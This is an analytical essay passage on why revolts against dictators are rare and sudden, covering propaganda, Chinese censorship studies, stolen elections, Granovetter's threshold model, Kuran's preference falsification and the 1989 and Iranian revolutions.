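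Malis and Smith (2022) study one source of such public information, a foreign power's diplomatic support for the ruler. Citizens infer from this support how secure he is, so a state visit may discourage a revolt even if it does not enlarge his police force.

### How a ruler can distort the signals

A ruler can also try to change what people see. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2013) models a regime whose propaganda, taken at face value, makes it look stronger than it is. In an earlier version, Edmond (2007) found that such propaganda can help a regime survive even when citizens are perfectly rational, and that it works if their signals are sufficiently precise. This is surprising because well-informed people might seem the hardest to fool.

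Part of the explanation is that some rulers have more reason than others to pay for propaganda. Those who are bound to fall would waste their money, and those in no danger hardly need it, so middling rulers have the most to gain from looking strong. A citizen who sees signs of strength therefore can't tell a strong ruler from a middling one who is bluffing. Even if she sees through the bluff, she has to consider whether enough others have. Propaganda can work without persuading anyone that the ruler is good, as long as people believe he will be hard to remove.

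Open measures are riskier for an autocrat than hidden ones, because people may take them as a sign of fear. Lukyanov (2025), in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, models a policymaker who can visibly intervene to make an attack less appealing. When citizens' private information is fairly imprecise, being able to send this signal helps a policymaker in a strong position and harms one in a weak position. Economists don't assume that hidden distortion works, either. Kyriazis and Lou (2025), in *(In)Effectiveness of Signal Jamming in Regime-Change Games*, ask whether it improves a regime's chances of survival at all.

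### What Chinese censors remove

If waiting protects a ruler, he has less to fear from complaints than from news that people are acting together. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, tested whether China's censors work on this principle. They built a system that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, usually before a censor had read them, and checked repeatedly which had disappeared. They chose 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular online game. They collected more than 11 million posts over this and other periods.

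Censors removed about 13% of posts overall, most of them within a day. A topic's sensitivity made surprisingly little difference. Removal rates were 24% for topics the researchers had rated highly sensitive, 17% for those rated medium and 16% for those rated low.

The researchers then identified the event behind each of 87 sudden bursts of discussion. They counted an event as having "collective action potential" if it involved a protest or crowd outside the internet, concerned people who had organized such action before, or touched on the kind of nationalism that had led to protests. During bursts about these events, the removal rate averaged 27 percentage points higher than at other times for the same topic. It was 1 point lower during bursts about government policy and 4 points lower during bursts about other news.

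Criticizing the government did not seem to make a post more likely to be censored. Censors removed about 80% of posts about three events with collective action potential, including Ai's arrest and protests in Inner Mongolia, and about 10% of posts about three policy and news topics, including the one-child policy. Within each group, the rates were similar for critical and supportive posts. Censors left up a post calling the one-child policy brutal, but deleted one that condemned a bomber and praised the government's efforts on housing. They also deleted non-political rumours that iodized salt protected against radiation, which had set off a rush to the shops. King and colleagues concluded that Chinese people were "individually free but collectively in chains". The exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors, which censors removed at high rates all the time.

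This first study could not include posts that automatic filters had stopped before publication, so the same researchers ran an experiment, reported in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014). They opened accounts on 100 sites and submitted 1,200 posts, all written by hand, during three periods in 2013. Some posts were about current protests or similar events, such as a village's fight over farmland taken for a golf course, and others were about policies or scandals. For each event they wrote posts both for and against the government and assigned them to accounts at random.

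Writing about a collective action event raised the chance of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Whether a post opposed or supported the government had no clear effect on its chance of being censored, except possibly for one of the 12 events. Filters held back 40% of the submissions for review, and 63% of those never appeared, but the filters were bad at picking out posts about collective action, which human censors did instead. The researchers also set up a Chinese social media site for their use only and asked the software company's support staff how to censor it.

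The experiment is strong evidence that censors singled out news of collective action. It is weaker evidence that people were free to criticize the government, and later research has mostly challenged that claim. In *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) noted that many of the critical posts in the 2013 study coincided with official campaigns asking the public to comment on policy proposals. The government may tolerate criticism it has requested but still punish other criticism. Gueorguiev and Malesky proposed a more cautious version of the original thesis.

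Censorship also depends on who is speaking and where. *Censoring the Intellectual Public Space in China* (2023) analysed a leaked database of 144,280 articles from 2000 to 2020 from a leading Chinese website for essays and commentary. Censors had removed 5,406 of them. They tended to delete articles that contradicted basic policies, official history or state-approved values. The main predictor of whether they erased an author's work altogether was a record of derogatory attacks on the party's supreme leaders. An essayist who writes under his own name is in a different position from an anonymous poster, so both findings could be right. But a theory that concerns only crowds cannot explain why censors removed essayists' work.

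China Digital Times' *Netizen Voices* also records a two-month official campaign in autumn 2025 against content that incites pessimism, anxiety and other negative feelings. According to Index on Censorship's *China is punishing online influencers for spreading doom and gloom* (2025), the authorities temporarily took a well-known education influencer off social media. This may extend the same strategy, since people who read each other's gloomy posts learn that they are not alone. It may equally be an attempt to protect confidence in the economy.

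According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the more dissent governments suppress, the fewer examples they have for training systems to automate this work. Posts from foreign platforms are only a partial substitute, because political language inside China is different. General language models probably reduce this problem, since they can apply a written rule without thousands of examples.

What officials censor shows what they think is dangerous, but they could be mistaken. China is also an established dictatorship, whereas a rising autocrat often cannot delete news of a protest because independent newspapers and foreign platforms still carry it. He has to rely more on giving people no occasion to gather.

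### Stolen elections as a signal to everyone

Most abuses of power affect people one at a time. A Moscow driver who refused to pay a traffic policeman $100 and insisted on going to the police station ended up paying the station commander $200. His neighbours may have had similar experiences, but on other days and with other officials, so none of them had a reason to expect others to join them if they complained.

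A stolen national election is different because it wrongs all the opposition's voters on the same day. Each can expect the others to be angry too, and a larger crowd lowers the risk to each person in it. Success also matters more, since reversing the fraud would remove the ruler. Protesters have a deadline as well, because they need to win before the false victors take office. In terms of the town example, the theft raises q for everyone at once, and everyone knows it has.

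Between 2000 and 2005, governments fell after disputed elections in Serbia, Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan. In Serbia, President Slobodan Milošević called an early election for 24 September 2000, expecting to win easily. By 5 October, between 700,000 and a million people had converged on Belgrade, and he conceded defeat. Ukrainians had known for years about corruption under President Leonid Kuchma, and tapes that seemed to implicate him in serious crimes came out in 2000. Yet protests over the next three years never brought more than 50,000 people onto Kiev's streets. The mass protests came after the 2004 presidential election. In Georgia and Kyrgyzstan, the fraud was in parliamentary elections, but the presidents were still forced from office.

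Fraud works as a signal only if people are confident that it took place. In a model by Little, Tucker and LaGatta, elections matter because they give everyone public information. This helps explain why reports of fraud are so often central to post-election protests, and why election rules may be unenforceable without monitors. An independent count that the whole country hears about can serve the same purpose as the reading in the square.

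These four cases are not a fair sample, since they are famous for having succeeded. Other governments have stolen elections without facing large protests, and protesters in Belarus failed to overturn the result of the March 2006 election. In all four successes the security forces did not launch armed attacks on the crowds, and in several the opposition had spent years preparing. Fraud also doesn't remove the incentive to free ride, because once 100,000 people are in the square, the next person may still prefer to stay at home. But fraud does help explain why so many people came out that week and not earlier.

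### Harming one group at a time

A leader can avoid creating such a moment by never harming everybody at once. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens, made harder by differences they cannot easily resolve without someone to organize them.

The town might be divided into five groups of 20, say farmers, students, teachers, shopkeepers and a religious minority. This year the ruler seizes land from the farmers. A revolt still needs 40 people, so even if every farmer joins, 20 others must too. For a shopkeeper, who has lost nothing, the advantage of joining a successful revolt may be only 0.5 instead of 2, while joining a failed one still leaves her 10 worse off. She would need to be about 95% sure of success to join. The farmers need to be only 83% sure, but they can work out the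 shopkeepers' reasoning, so they stay home too.

Next year the ruler closes the students' union, and the year after that he cuts the teachers' pensions. After five years he has harmed all 100 people, but never more than 20 in any one year. The farmers may also have little desire to help the students, who didn't help them.

All five groups would be safer if they agreed beforehand to treat an attack on any of them as the signal for all to act. That agreement works only if they recognize the same events as attacks. Shopkeepers may think that the farmers' land really belonged to the state, or that the students deserved what happened to them, and a farmer who expects them to think so has no reason to act first.

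## How hidden dissent builds up and breaks out

A farmer could ask the shopkeepers whether they would stand by him, but they may not answer honestly. Anyone who admits to hating the ruler risks her job or freedom if the wrong person hears, so she may praise him in public even if she curses him at home. This preference falsification makes the problem of waiting worse, because when most people hide their views, each opponent may think she is almost alone. The townspeople who found the leaflet at least knew that everyone wanted the ruler gone, even if they couldn't tell who else knew it.

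Such a population can stay quiet for decades and then revolt within weeks. The reason is easier to see in a simpler case, where nobody hides their views but people differ in how many others must act before they join in.

### How one person can decide whether a crowd riots

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the share of the crowd he must see rioting before he joins. The threshold depends on what he would gain from rioting and on the risk of arrest, which falls as the riot grows. Two people with the same threshold may therefore have very different politics.

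Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, meaning the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, and the rest follow in turn until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins. Newspapers would report a mob of radicals in the first case and one troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

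A small difference in thresholds can also have a large effect in crowds where they are less regularly spaced. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people riot if the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds vary, is just under 12.2 points, but nearly all 100 do if it is just over 12.2. The average threshold is the same in both crowds, but the more varied crowd has slightly more people with low thresholds, just enough for the riot to spread from the first handful to the rest.

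Chance can also give two cities with the same mix of people quite different histories of unrest. Suppose 1% of a large city's residents have each threshold from 0 to 99, and crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37% of these crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14% contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. So about half of all crowds produce at most one rioter.

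Friendships can change the result again. If people give friends twice the weight of strangers, someone with a threshold of 50% may join when only 48 of 100 people are rioting. If 15 of his 20 friends are among the rioters, the weighted share of rioters is 52.5%. When Granovetter's team added friendships to simulations of the crowd with evenly spaced thresholds, the most common result was a single rioter instead of 100.

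### Why people hide what they want

Granovetter took thresholds as given. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explained where they come from under a government that people are afraid to criticize, and why nobody can see them. In his model, the government stands at 0 on a political scale and the opposition at 1. Each person has a private preference, which is the position she would take in a secret ballot, and a public preference, which is the position she declares. Her declaration affects her in two ways:

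- Reputational utility covers the rewards and punishments she gets for publicly taking a side. It rises with that side's share of the population, since a larger movement offers its members more company and support.
- The utility of integrity is what she gains by being honest. It falls as her public position moves away from her private one.

She declares for the side with the higher total. Kuran left out the benefit of living under a better government, because one voice hardly changes who rules. Tullock made the same assumption, but Tullock's rebels switch as soon as the rewards favour the other side, even if they loathe its programme. With integrity included, Kuran could explain why some supporters of the Shah of Iran stayed loyal, at great risk to themselves, even after he had fallen. They preferred him so strongly that lying would have cost them more than it cost others. (Tännsjö's arithmetic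 implies that people who care about strangers may count the political outcome after all. That would lower their thresholds whenever they think their help might be decisive.)

An invented example shows how the two kinds of utility produce a threshold. In this example, publicly supporting either side earns 1 point of reputation plus 10 times that side's share of the population. Integrity is worth 10 points for complete honesty and nothing for declaring the exact opposite of what one thinks. A woman with a private preference of 0.7 then gets 7 points of integrity from backing the opposition and 3 from backing the government.

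| Share she expects to oppose openly | Total if she backs the government | Total if she backs the opposition |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 + 3 = 14 | 1 + 7 = 8 |
| 30% | 8 + 3 = 11 | 4 + 7 = 11 |
| 40% | 7 + 3 = 10 | 5 + 7 = 12 |

Kuran's threshold function gives the private preference at which people switch sides for each level of expected opposition. In this example, where 0 is full support for the government and 1 is full support for the opposition, that preference is 1 minus the expected share of people in opposition. A woman at 0.7 would switch when she expects 30% of people to oppose the government. A man at 0.4, who mildly prefers the government, would switch at 60%. He would join a revolution he doesn't want because the benefit of siding with so many others would outweigh his discomfort at hiding his real preference.

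### Tipping points that nobody can see

Kuran assumed that everyone expects the same share of people to oppose the government openly. In his first example, everyone expects 70%, but at that expectation only 20% are hostile enough to the government to oppose it openly. People then lower their expectation, so fewer of them join in, and open opposition shrinks to zero. An equilibrium is a level of opposition that comes about when people expect it. It is stable if a small disturbance dies away and unstable if the disturbance grows.

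He then compared two situations that look identical from outside, since nobody openly opposes the government in either. In one, private opinion has turned against the government, and public opposition has three equilibria, at 0%, 50% and 80%. The first and last are stable, while the one at 50% is unstable and acts as a tipping point. If some event leads people to expect 40% opposition, fewer than 40% openly oppose the government, and opposition falls back to zero. If it leads them to expect 60%, more than 60% do, and opposition grows to 80%.

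In the other situation, the opposition has also become better at rewarding its supporters, perhaps with money from abroad. The tipping point is now 0.2, and beyond it opposition grows until it includes everyone.

Kuran proposed a measure of "revolutionary potential" that rises with the size of the possible change and falls with the size of the jolt needed to start it. It is the distance from the status quo to the new equilibrium, minus the distance from the status quo to the tipping point, divided by the largest possible jump. The status quo is 0 and the largest jump is 1, so the two situations score

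0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

The measure is rough, because a country with a tipping point of 0.1 and a new equilibrium of 0.4 would also score 0.3, although far less opposition would set off the change. Nor would that change be a revolution in Kuran's sense, which requires a shift of more than 0.5. The shares also weight people by influence, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. A tipping point of 0.2 might therefore be reached by much less than a fifth of the population, if influential people came out in opposition.

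### Ten people and one changed threshold

Kuran gave a smaller example in *Now out of Never* (1991), his article on the East European revolutions of 1989. Ten people have these thresholds, in per cent:

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The first person opposes the government whatever anyone else does. She makes up 10% of the group, and everybody else needs to see at least 20%, so she remains alone. Then something makes the second person slightly bolder, perhaps a humiliating encounter with an official, and his threshold drops from 20 to 10:

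0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The second person joins the first, which raises open opposition to 20% of the group and brings out the third. That makes 30% and brings out the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are in open opposition. Eight people changed sides, although only one person's threshold had changed.

Small differences in thresholds determine how far such a chain runs. If the third person's threshold had been 30, opposition would have stopped at two people. A group that is readier to revolt on average can also show less open opposition. Suppose one person has a threshold of 0, seven have thresholds of 20, and the last two have thresholds of 60 and 100. The average is 30, compared with 46 in the group that revolted, yet the first person remains alone because nobody is willing to be second.

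This chain works like the one in Granovetter's riot, and the 1991 article cites his work on such bandwagons. *The dynamics of revolutions* (Michaeli and Spiro, 2017) also credits him with the two-option model that Kuran applied. Kuran added the distinction between what people want and what they declare. Because his citizens hide their opposition, they see a crowd that appears to support the government, whereas Granovetter's rioters see only that nobody has started.

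### Discontent, surprise and hindsight

Like Tullock, Kuran thought that misery alone does not cause revolts. He quoted a Russian revolutionary journal, *Narodnaya Volya*: "No village has ever revolted merely because it was hungry". He also cited a study of France between 1830 and 1960 that found no correlation between collective violence and discontent.

In 1989 he went further and argued that growing private discontent can prepare a revolution but can't start one by itself. In the diagrams behind this claim, even the most hostile person stays loyal when she expects no open opposition, so more hostility doesn't lead anyone to oppose the government openly. His own ten-person example is hard to reconcile with the claim, because it includes someone who opposes the government whatever others do. A little more anger in the person next most willing to join is then enough to start a revolution.

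Preference falsification misleads a government's opponents as well as its police. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes a former Nazi on ordinary Germans under Hitler: "How would anybody know what somebody else opposes or doesn't oppose?"

Kuran's main example was Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the monarchy ended, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. The Soviet Union, China and Britain supported him almost to the end. Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the revolution, declared in public that the monarchy was about to collapse, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. As late as December, his aides were looking for a country that would take Khomeini when his French visa ran out the following April.

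A small change can be enough to start a revolt in a population this close to one. Kuran thought the French and Iranian revolutions began largely because repression had loosened, which made criticism safer. The Shah, hoping to pre-empt American pressure over human rights, had given the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians brought before military courts.

In Petrograd in February 1917, several crowds happened to be in the streets on the same day: people queuing for food, 20,000 workers locked out of their factory, off-duty soldiers looking for amusement and women marching for Women's Day. The Tsar's usual regiments were at the front, and their inexperienced replacements fell apart when they met the crowds. The dynasty fell within four days. At the start of that year, Lenin had predicted in a speech in Switzerland that his generation would die before the revolution came.

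A revolution looks inevitable afterwards. People reveal grievances they had hidden, and those who served the old regime say they had always opposed it. Historians then find plenty of causes. Kuran objected, for example, to Marxist accounts that trace the 1917 revolution to a growing number of strikes, because there were far fewer strikes in the decade before the revolution than in the previous decade. In experiments, people who know how something turned out overestimate what they or anyone else could have foreseen, and training reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it.

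Hindsight also weakens some of the evidence for Kuran's theory. Four years before the revolution, the Shah founded a party, and most politically important Iranians rushed to join it. Many said later that they had privately resented joining, but Kuran admitted in a footnote that they had a strong incentive to say this.

The same doubt arises where the only pressure is social. Sunstein reports recent conversations in which people said that they had never liked diversity programmes but couldn't say so until now. Some of them are probably telling the truth, but others may be hiding their real views now.

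### How silence can protect a rising autocrat

Kuran's examples begin with a government that nearly everyone supports in public. A rising autocrat starts with many people criticizing him openly, so he needs open opposition to shrink instead of grow. In the first of Kuran's two situations, open opposition of 80% is stable. But if a leader could push it below 50%, it would keep falling to zero without anyone changing their private opinion.

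The example of the ten people shows how this might happen. Nine of them openly criticize a new leader. Their thresholds, the number of other critics each needs in order to speak out, are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 8. The leader then has a few critics dismissed from their jobs, which raises each of the nine thresholds by one. The person who needed eight others now needs nine but has only eight, so he falls silent. The next person now needs eight but has only seven left, so he falls silent too. This continues down to the first person, who now needs one other critic and has none.

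Real thresholds are unlikely to be so evenly spaced. If three of the ten would speak out whatever the consequences, the number speaking out would stop falling at three, and those three would be enough to bring the others back once the pressure eased. A leader therefore has reason to focus on jailing, bankrupting or driving abroad the few critics who speak out without waiting for others to join them.

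Displays of support help a rising autocrat even if nobody quite believes them, just as propaganda can work on people who see through it. Each person who attends a rally, signs a loyalty pledge or joins the party for safety makes joining in look a little safer to the next person.

After the Shah fell, Khomeini was a rising autocrat. The crowds that had brought him to power included secular intellectuals, communists, rich industrialists and women who did not wear the veil, many of whom stood to lose from rule by the clergy. Kuran argued that the new rulers remembered how quickly the Shah's support had vanished and feared losing their own as quickly. They executed or imprisoned thousands of people who had risked their lives in the demonstrations against the Shah. They closed the universities for two years and made criticism of Islam a punishable offence. The Mojahedin, a left-wing party, tried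 to start a second uprising with strikes and demonstrations but failed.

Hidden dissent does less to protect an elected leader in a working democracy, because secret ballots and independent polls show roughly how many people oppose him, and newspapers publish the results. Until he has damaged these institutions, hidden dissent among ordinary voters can explain only a small part of his success. It may matter earlier among legislators, officials and business owners, who take positions under their own names and can be punished individually.

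### Who moves first

Everyone in Kuran's model faces the same rewards and punishments and chooses between only two positions. The order in which people openly oppose the regime therefore depends only on their private views, and those most hostile to it always go first. Michaeli and Spiro point out that many revolutions did not happen this way. Moderate liberals and moderate conservatives started the Egyptian protests of 2011, while the Muslim Brotherhood and the Salafis, the regime's harshest critics, joined last. Moderates or members of the ruling parties also started many of the revolutions in Eastern Europe between 1989 and 1991.

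In Michaeli and Spiro's own model, people can choose how far to dissent. The regime stands at R on a political scale, a citizen's true view is t, and she takes a public stance s somewhere between the two. She chooses the stance that minimizes

|s − t|^α + K × |s − R|^β.

The first term is her discomfort at misstating her view, and the second is her punishment. K is the regime's strength, which falls as dissent spreads. If α is below 1, a small lie feels almost as bad as a big one. If β is below 1, the regime punishes mild criticism almost as harshly as severe criticism.

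The table applies this formula to a moderate whose view is 0.25 away from the regime's and an extremist whose view is 0.81 away. With these values, each does best either to stay silent or to speak her mind fully.

| Situation | Moderate's cost of silence and of speaking | Extremist's cost of silence and of speaking | Who speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime punishes even mild criticism harshly (α = 1, β = 0.5, K = 0.7) | 0.25 and 0.35 | 0.81 and 0.63 | Extremist |
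| People find even small lies hard to bear (α = 0.5, β = 1, K = 1.4) | 0.50 and 0.35 | 0.90 and 1.13 | Moderate |

In the second row, the extremist has stronger objections than the moderates but stays silent because the punishment for voicing them would be too heavy. She speaks out too once the moderates have weakened the regime enough to bring K below about 1.1. Michaeli and Spiro see this pattern in Egypt and the first row's pattern in Iran, where Khomeini's followers began with fierce dissent and more moderate groups joined later.

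If α and β are both 2, everyone voices part of what they think. At K = 1 they state a position halfway between the regime's and their own, and at K = 0.5 they move two-thirds of the way towards their own. The extremists lead throughout, but their demands start mild and grow. Michaeli and Spiro's examples are the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 and the revolution that overthrew South Korea's President Rhee in 1960.

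Where a regime punishes mild criticism harshly, its place on the political spectrum matters as well. A left-wing regime first faces dissent from the far right. The revolt is fragile while only the right takes part, and it gains momentum if the far left joins. President Francisco Madero of Mexico, a centrist, had opponents on both sides almost from the start. Any concession to one side would have angered the other, and he was overthrown in February 1913, fifteen months after taking office.

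Michaeli and Spiro present these cases as illustrations rather than a test. A test would require estimating α and β before a revolution starts, because otherwise one could explain almost any order of events by choosing the values afterwards.

Their claim that two-option models always have extremists protest first is also too strong. The Muslim Brotherhood may have held back because it expected harsher punishment than the liberals did. Granovetter's thresholds allow for this because they combine all of a person's costs and benefits, so someone very hostile to the regime can still have a high threshold. Kuran's model rules it out only because, for simplicity, he gave everyone the same penalties. Allowing for degrees of dissent has a clearer advantage in explaining how protesters who start by asking for reforms end up demanding that the regime go.

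### How far each person can see

Kuran's assumption that everyone has the same estimate of open opposition is also unrealistic, because people judge largely by those around them. If a woman has four neighbours and one of them is a dissident, she sees 25% opposition, even if he is the only dissident in the country. With a threshold of 20%, she would join him. Someone with a lower threshold on a loyal street might stay at home while thousands march in the next city.

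Political scientists have explored this with agent-based models, computer simulations of many artificial people who each follow simple rules. With some refinements to Kuran's theory, the simulations produced rare but sweeping cascades, like those in history. How much people knew about the behaviour of the whole population strongly affected the chance of a cascade. How far the early followers could see mattered considerably more than the influence of those who spoke out first. This fits the ten-person example, in which the first opponent had been there all along and the outcome depended on the second.

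Makowsky and Rubin (2013), in *An Agent-Based Model of Centralized Institutions, Social Network Technology, and Revolution*, varied how centralized power was and how far people's social networks reached. People hid their preferences more when power was more centralized, and less when their networks reached further. But centralized societies had larger cascades, and wider networks increased this difference. A leader who centralizes power may therefore get more outward loyalty but risk losing more of it at once.

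A researcher who runs a simulation knows everyone's private preferences because the researcher set them. Frightened and contented people in a real country may behave the same way, so observers cannot tell from outward calm whether dissent is hidden or absent.

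## Whether opposition is really hidden

East Germany is the best-documented case of public loyalty vanishing. After the local elections of May 1989, the authorities announced that nearly 99% of voters had backed the official list. In March 1990, at the country's first free national election, the renamed ruling party won 16%. The historian Gieseke (2015) writes of a "silent majority" that delivered its verdict that day. Fraud accounted for part of the 99%, and ten months of upheaval must have changed some minds. Even so, few people can have moved from sincere loyalty to opposition so quickly without earlier doubts.

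### What East Germans said about 1989

For *Now out of Never*, Kuran had the Allensbach Institute, a West German polling organisation, add a question to its survey of East Germans in February and March 1990. The institute asked them whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said yes, 18% said yes but not so fast, and 76% said it had surprised them completely. Since people tend to overestimate what they foresaw, the true share who were completely surprised may have been higher.

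West Germans could speak freely to pollsters, and few of them expected reunification either. *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)*, from German History in Documents and Images, records that in 1989 only 6% "absolutely" expected the two states to unite in the foreseeable future, and another 17% thought it probable.

We would expect surprise whether discontent was hidden or new, and some of it was new. In surveys by an East German youth research institute in Leipzig, the share of apprentices who identified strongly with their state fell from 51% in 1985 to 18% in October 1988. Many young people were therefore revealing the change to the government's own researchers, but the public could not detect it because such results stayed secret. Every issue of the Czechoslovak government's bulletin on public opinion carried a reminder that it was not meant "even for your friends and acquaintances".

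### The Monday demonstrations in Leipzig

East Germans had revolted openly once before, in June 1953, when the government crushed an uprising of 500,000 people. The political scientist Lohmann (1997) recounts in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* that mass demonstrations were then unheard of until the autumn of 1989, when people in Leipzig marched on thirteen consecutive Mondays. Several thousand came on 25 September, about 70,000 on 9 October and more than 300,000 on 6 November, three days before the Berlin Wall fell.

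Lohmann had analysed these marches and later ones, 42 in all up to 1991, in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*. Kuran assumes that citizens know they dislike the regime and discover that others do too. In Lohmann's explanation, they know only their own experience of the regime and judge from the size of a march how bad other people's experience has been. A clerk who thought he had merely been unlucky with the housing office may conclude, when 70,000 people march, that the whole system is rotten. This would also explain why the marches slowly died out after the regime's record had become public, since people then had little new to learn from them.

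The official press did little to spread the news. According to Berliner Zeitung (2025), reporting on a study of how the protests spread across the country from Leipzig, the party press first reported a demonstration on 17 October. The notice was a few lines long, and the leadership had given instructions to print it on page two.

The turnout figures fit both Kuran's account and Lohmann's. They also fit a simpler one, in which people's opinions stayed the same and each Monday without shooting made the next march look safer. Choosing between the three would require knowing what the marchers believed at the time, but researchers asked them only later. For *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* (1995), Karl-Dieter Opp, Peter Voss and Christiane Gern surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents in November and December 1990, along with 209 members of opposition groups. Many said they had believed their own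 participation would make a difference. Opp and his co-authors considered this belief a useful illusion that helped people overcome the temptation to free ride.

Lohmann objected that the belief might have been accurate. In her example, ten people would each bear a private burden by protesting, and a revolt needs three of them. In one possible equilibrium, each person has a 28% chance of joining and a 28% chance of being decisive. The example supports her objection much less for a crowd of 70,000. Her stronger objection was that the respondents already knew they had won, and would probably have answered differently after a defeat. Opp replied that survey data reveal more about protesters' attitudes than a formal model with unrealistic assumptions does. That may be true, but answers given a year after a victory are poor evidence of what people thought before it.

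### Iran in 1978

The Iranian revolution surprised foreign intelligence services and even Khomeini. Kuran adds that demonstrations had already begun when the CIA judged the Shah secure in September 1977, and that the agency treated them in its study as minor disturbances. When the Shah's wife first heard Khomeini's name, in May 1978, she asked who "this Khomeini" was. In June the Shah still believed that the demonstrators came from a fanatical fringe. The leaders of Tudeh, the pro-Soviet communist party, thought so too, and later lost their posts for it. Their mistake is especially strong evidence because, unlike the Shah's courtiers, they had no reason to flatter him.

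There is some direct evidence that Iranians had been hiding their views. High officials criticized the lavish celebrations of the monarchy's 2,500th anniversary, but only among family and close friends. Clerics who later became prominent revolutionaries said little against the Shah until shortly before the uprising, and some worked for organizations linked to his government. But these people were near the top, and nobody measured how common concealment was among other Iranians.

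The enormous crowds also don't prove that earlier opposition was just as widespread, and Kuran himself gives two reasons why it might not have been. First, Khomeini changed what people wanted, partly by promising different things to the devout, the poor and the Marxists. Second, as his movement grew, government employees went on strike partly because they feared punishment if they were still on the Shah's side when he fell. So by January 1979, some of the people in the streets were hiding a preference for the Shah.

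The sociologist Kurzman (2011), in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation*, draws a more radical lesson from Iran. Explaining a revolution by certain causes implies that anyone who knew of them beforehand would have expected it. But if the participants were mostly confused about what was going on, understanding their experience may undermine every such explanation. This is also a problem for Kuran's model, because someone who has no idea what she will do next week hardly has a definite threshold to conceal.

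### Governments that did not shoot

Slantchev and Matush (2016) argue in *The Authoritarian Wager* that 1989 was a surprise because almost everyone had assumed communist governments would defend themselves by force, as they had in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956, and as China's government did in June 1989. By the mid-1980s, specialists had already noted Eastern Europe's economic decline and forecast popular unrest, and the region had seen mass protests before. On this view, Kuran's cascade can explain why people came out, but the outcome depended on whether the state dispersed the first few thousand.

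Slantchev and Matush think the governments could have done so and chose not to. They use a model to explain why. A regime survives unless somebody challenges it, so its supporters can stay at home and still get what they want, whereas its opponents lose unless they act. Repression that makes all political activity dangerous therefore keeps supporters at home too. A ruler who can't repress hard enough to deter his opponents may do better to stop repressing, because supporters who see that he might fall have a reason to turn out for him. If he has overestimated how many supporters he has, he falls with little resistance.

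That last possibility makes hidden dissent relevant again, since a ruler who has frightened everyone into praising him will struggle to judge his support. It is less clear whether East Germany's leaders made such a bet. Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall* describes a real danger of military intervention in Leipzig on 9 October, and partly credits the leadership's restraint for the peaceful outcome. Slantchev and Matush point out that East German forces did disperse demonstrators when ordered to. But nobody knows whether they would have obeyed an order to fire on 70,000 people, and the leaders may not have known either.

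Romania's government did shoot, and more than 1,100 people died. *Theories of Collective Action and Revolution* (Hall 2000) finds that no single theory accounts for the Romanian revolution, although the speed of Nicolae Ceauşescu's fall seems at first to fit Kuran's. A party congress unanimously re-elected Ceauşescu in late November 1989, and a month later he was dead. Several people had already spoken out, including a poet, a university lecturer and six former senior communists who signed a public letter, but nobody followed them. The secret police had spread rumours that critics within the party served the Soviet Union, which isolated them from a strongly anti-Russian public.

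The protest that did spread began in Timişoara, over the attempted eviction of a Hungarian pastor. Repression had not eased there, but the city was close enough to Yugoslavia and Hungary to receive their broadcasts about the other revolutions. Hall agrees with Kuran that people acted partly on what they expected others to do, but he gives as much weight to whether groups already shared an organisation and an identity, and to the army's decision to abandon Ceauşescu. A count of thresholds would not capture these factors, or the fact that the six signatories, though first movers, were the kind of people ordinary Romanians had no wish to join.

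### Whether the theory can be wrong

The writer Tom Slee argues in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) that cascade models leave out organisations, identity and symbols because these are hard to program, and that researchers then mistake the omission for a finding. He also doubts that people are safer in larger crowds. Protesters in Tiananmen Square did not become safer as their numbers grew, because a government can ignore a small protest but not a huge one.

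The East German evidence on organisation is mixed. Dale cites a survey of about 200 randomly chosen people, in which 45% had joined at least one demonstration but only 5.5% belonged to a civic organisation. No group organised the gathering of 9 October. But the marches grew out of weekly peace prayers at a Leipzig church, which gave people a time and a place that nobody had to announce.

Slee's most serious objection is that one can diagnose preference falsification only after an uprising, since outward calm doesn't show whether people are hiding their opposition. If a quiet nation suddenly revolts, the theory seems confirmed, because it predicts that uprisings will come as a surprise. If the nation stays quiet, one can always say that the right trigger hasn't come yet.

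In *Now out of Never*, Kuran named two things that would count against his theory: a rival theory that accurately predicted future revolutions, or proof that preference falsification had played no part in the unexpected revolutions of the past. Nobody has produced such a rival theory, and the proof is nearly impossible to obtain because it would require knowing what people privately thought decades ago. His 1989 article had been more hopeful, suggesting that pollsters might soon be able to track how close a society was to revolution, although publishing the result might itself start the revolution or prompt the government to prevent it.

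So a fairer test is to measure private opinion while the ruler is still in power and compare it with what people say openly.

### How a list experiment works

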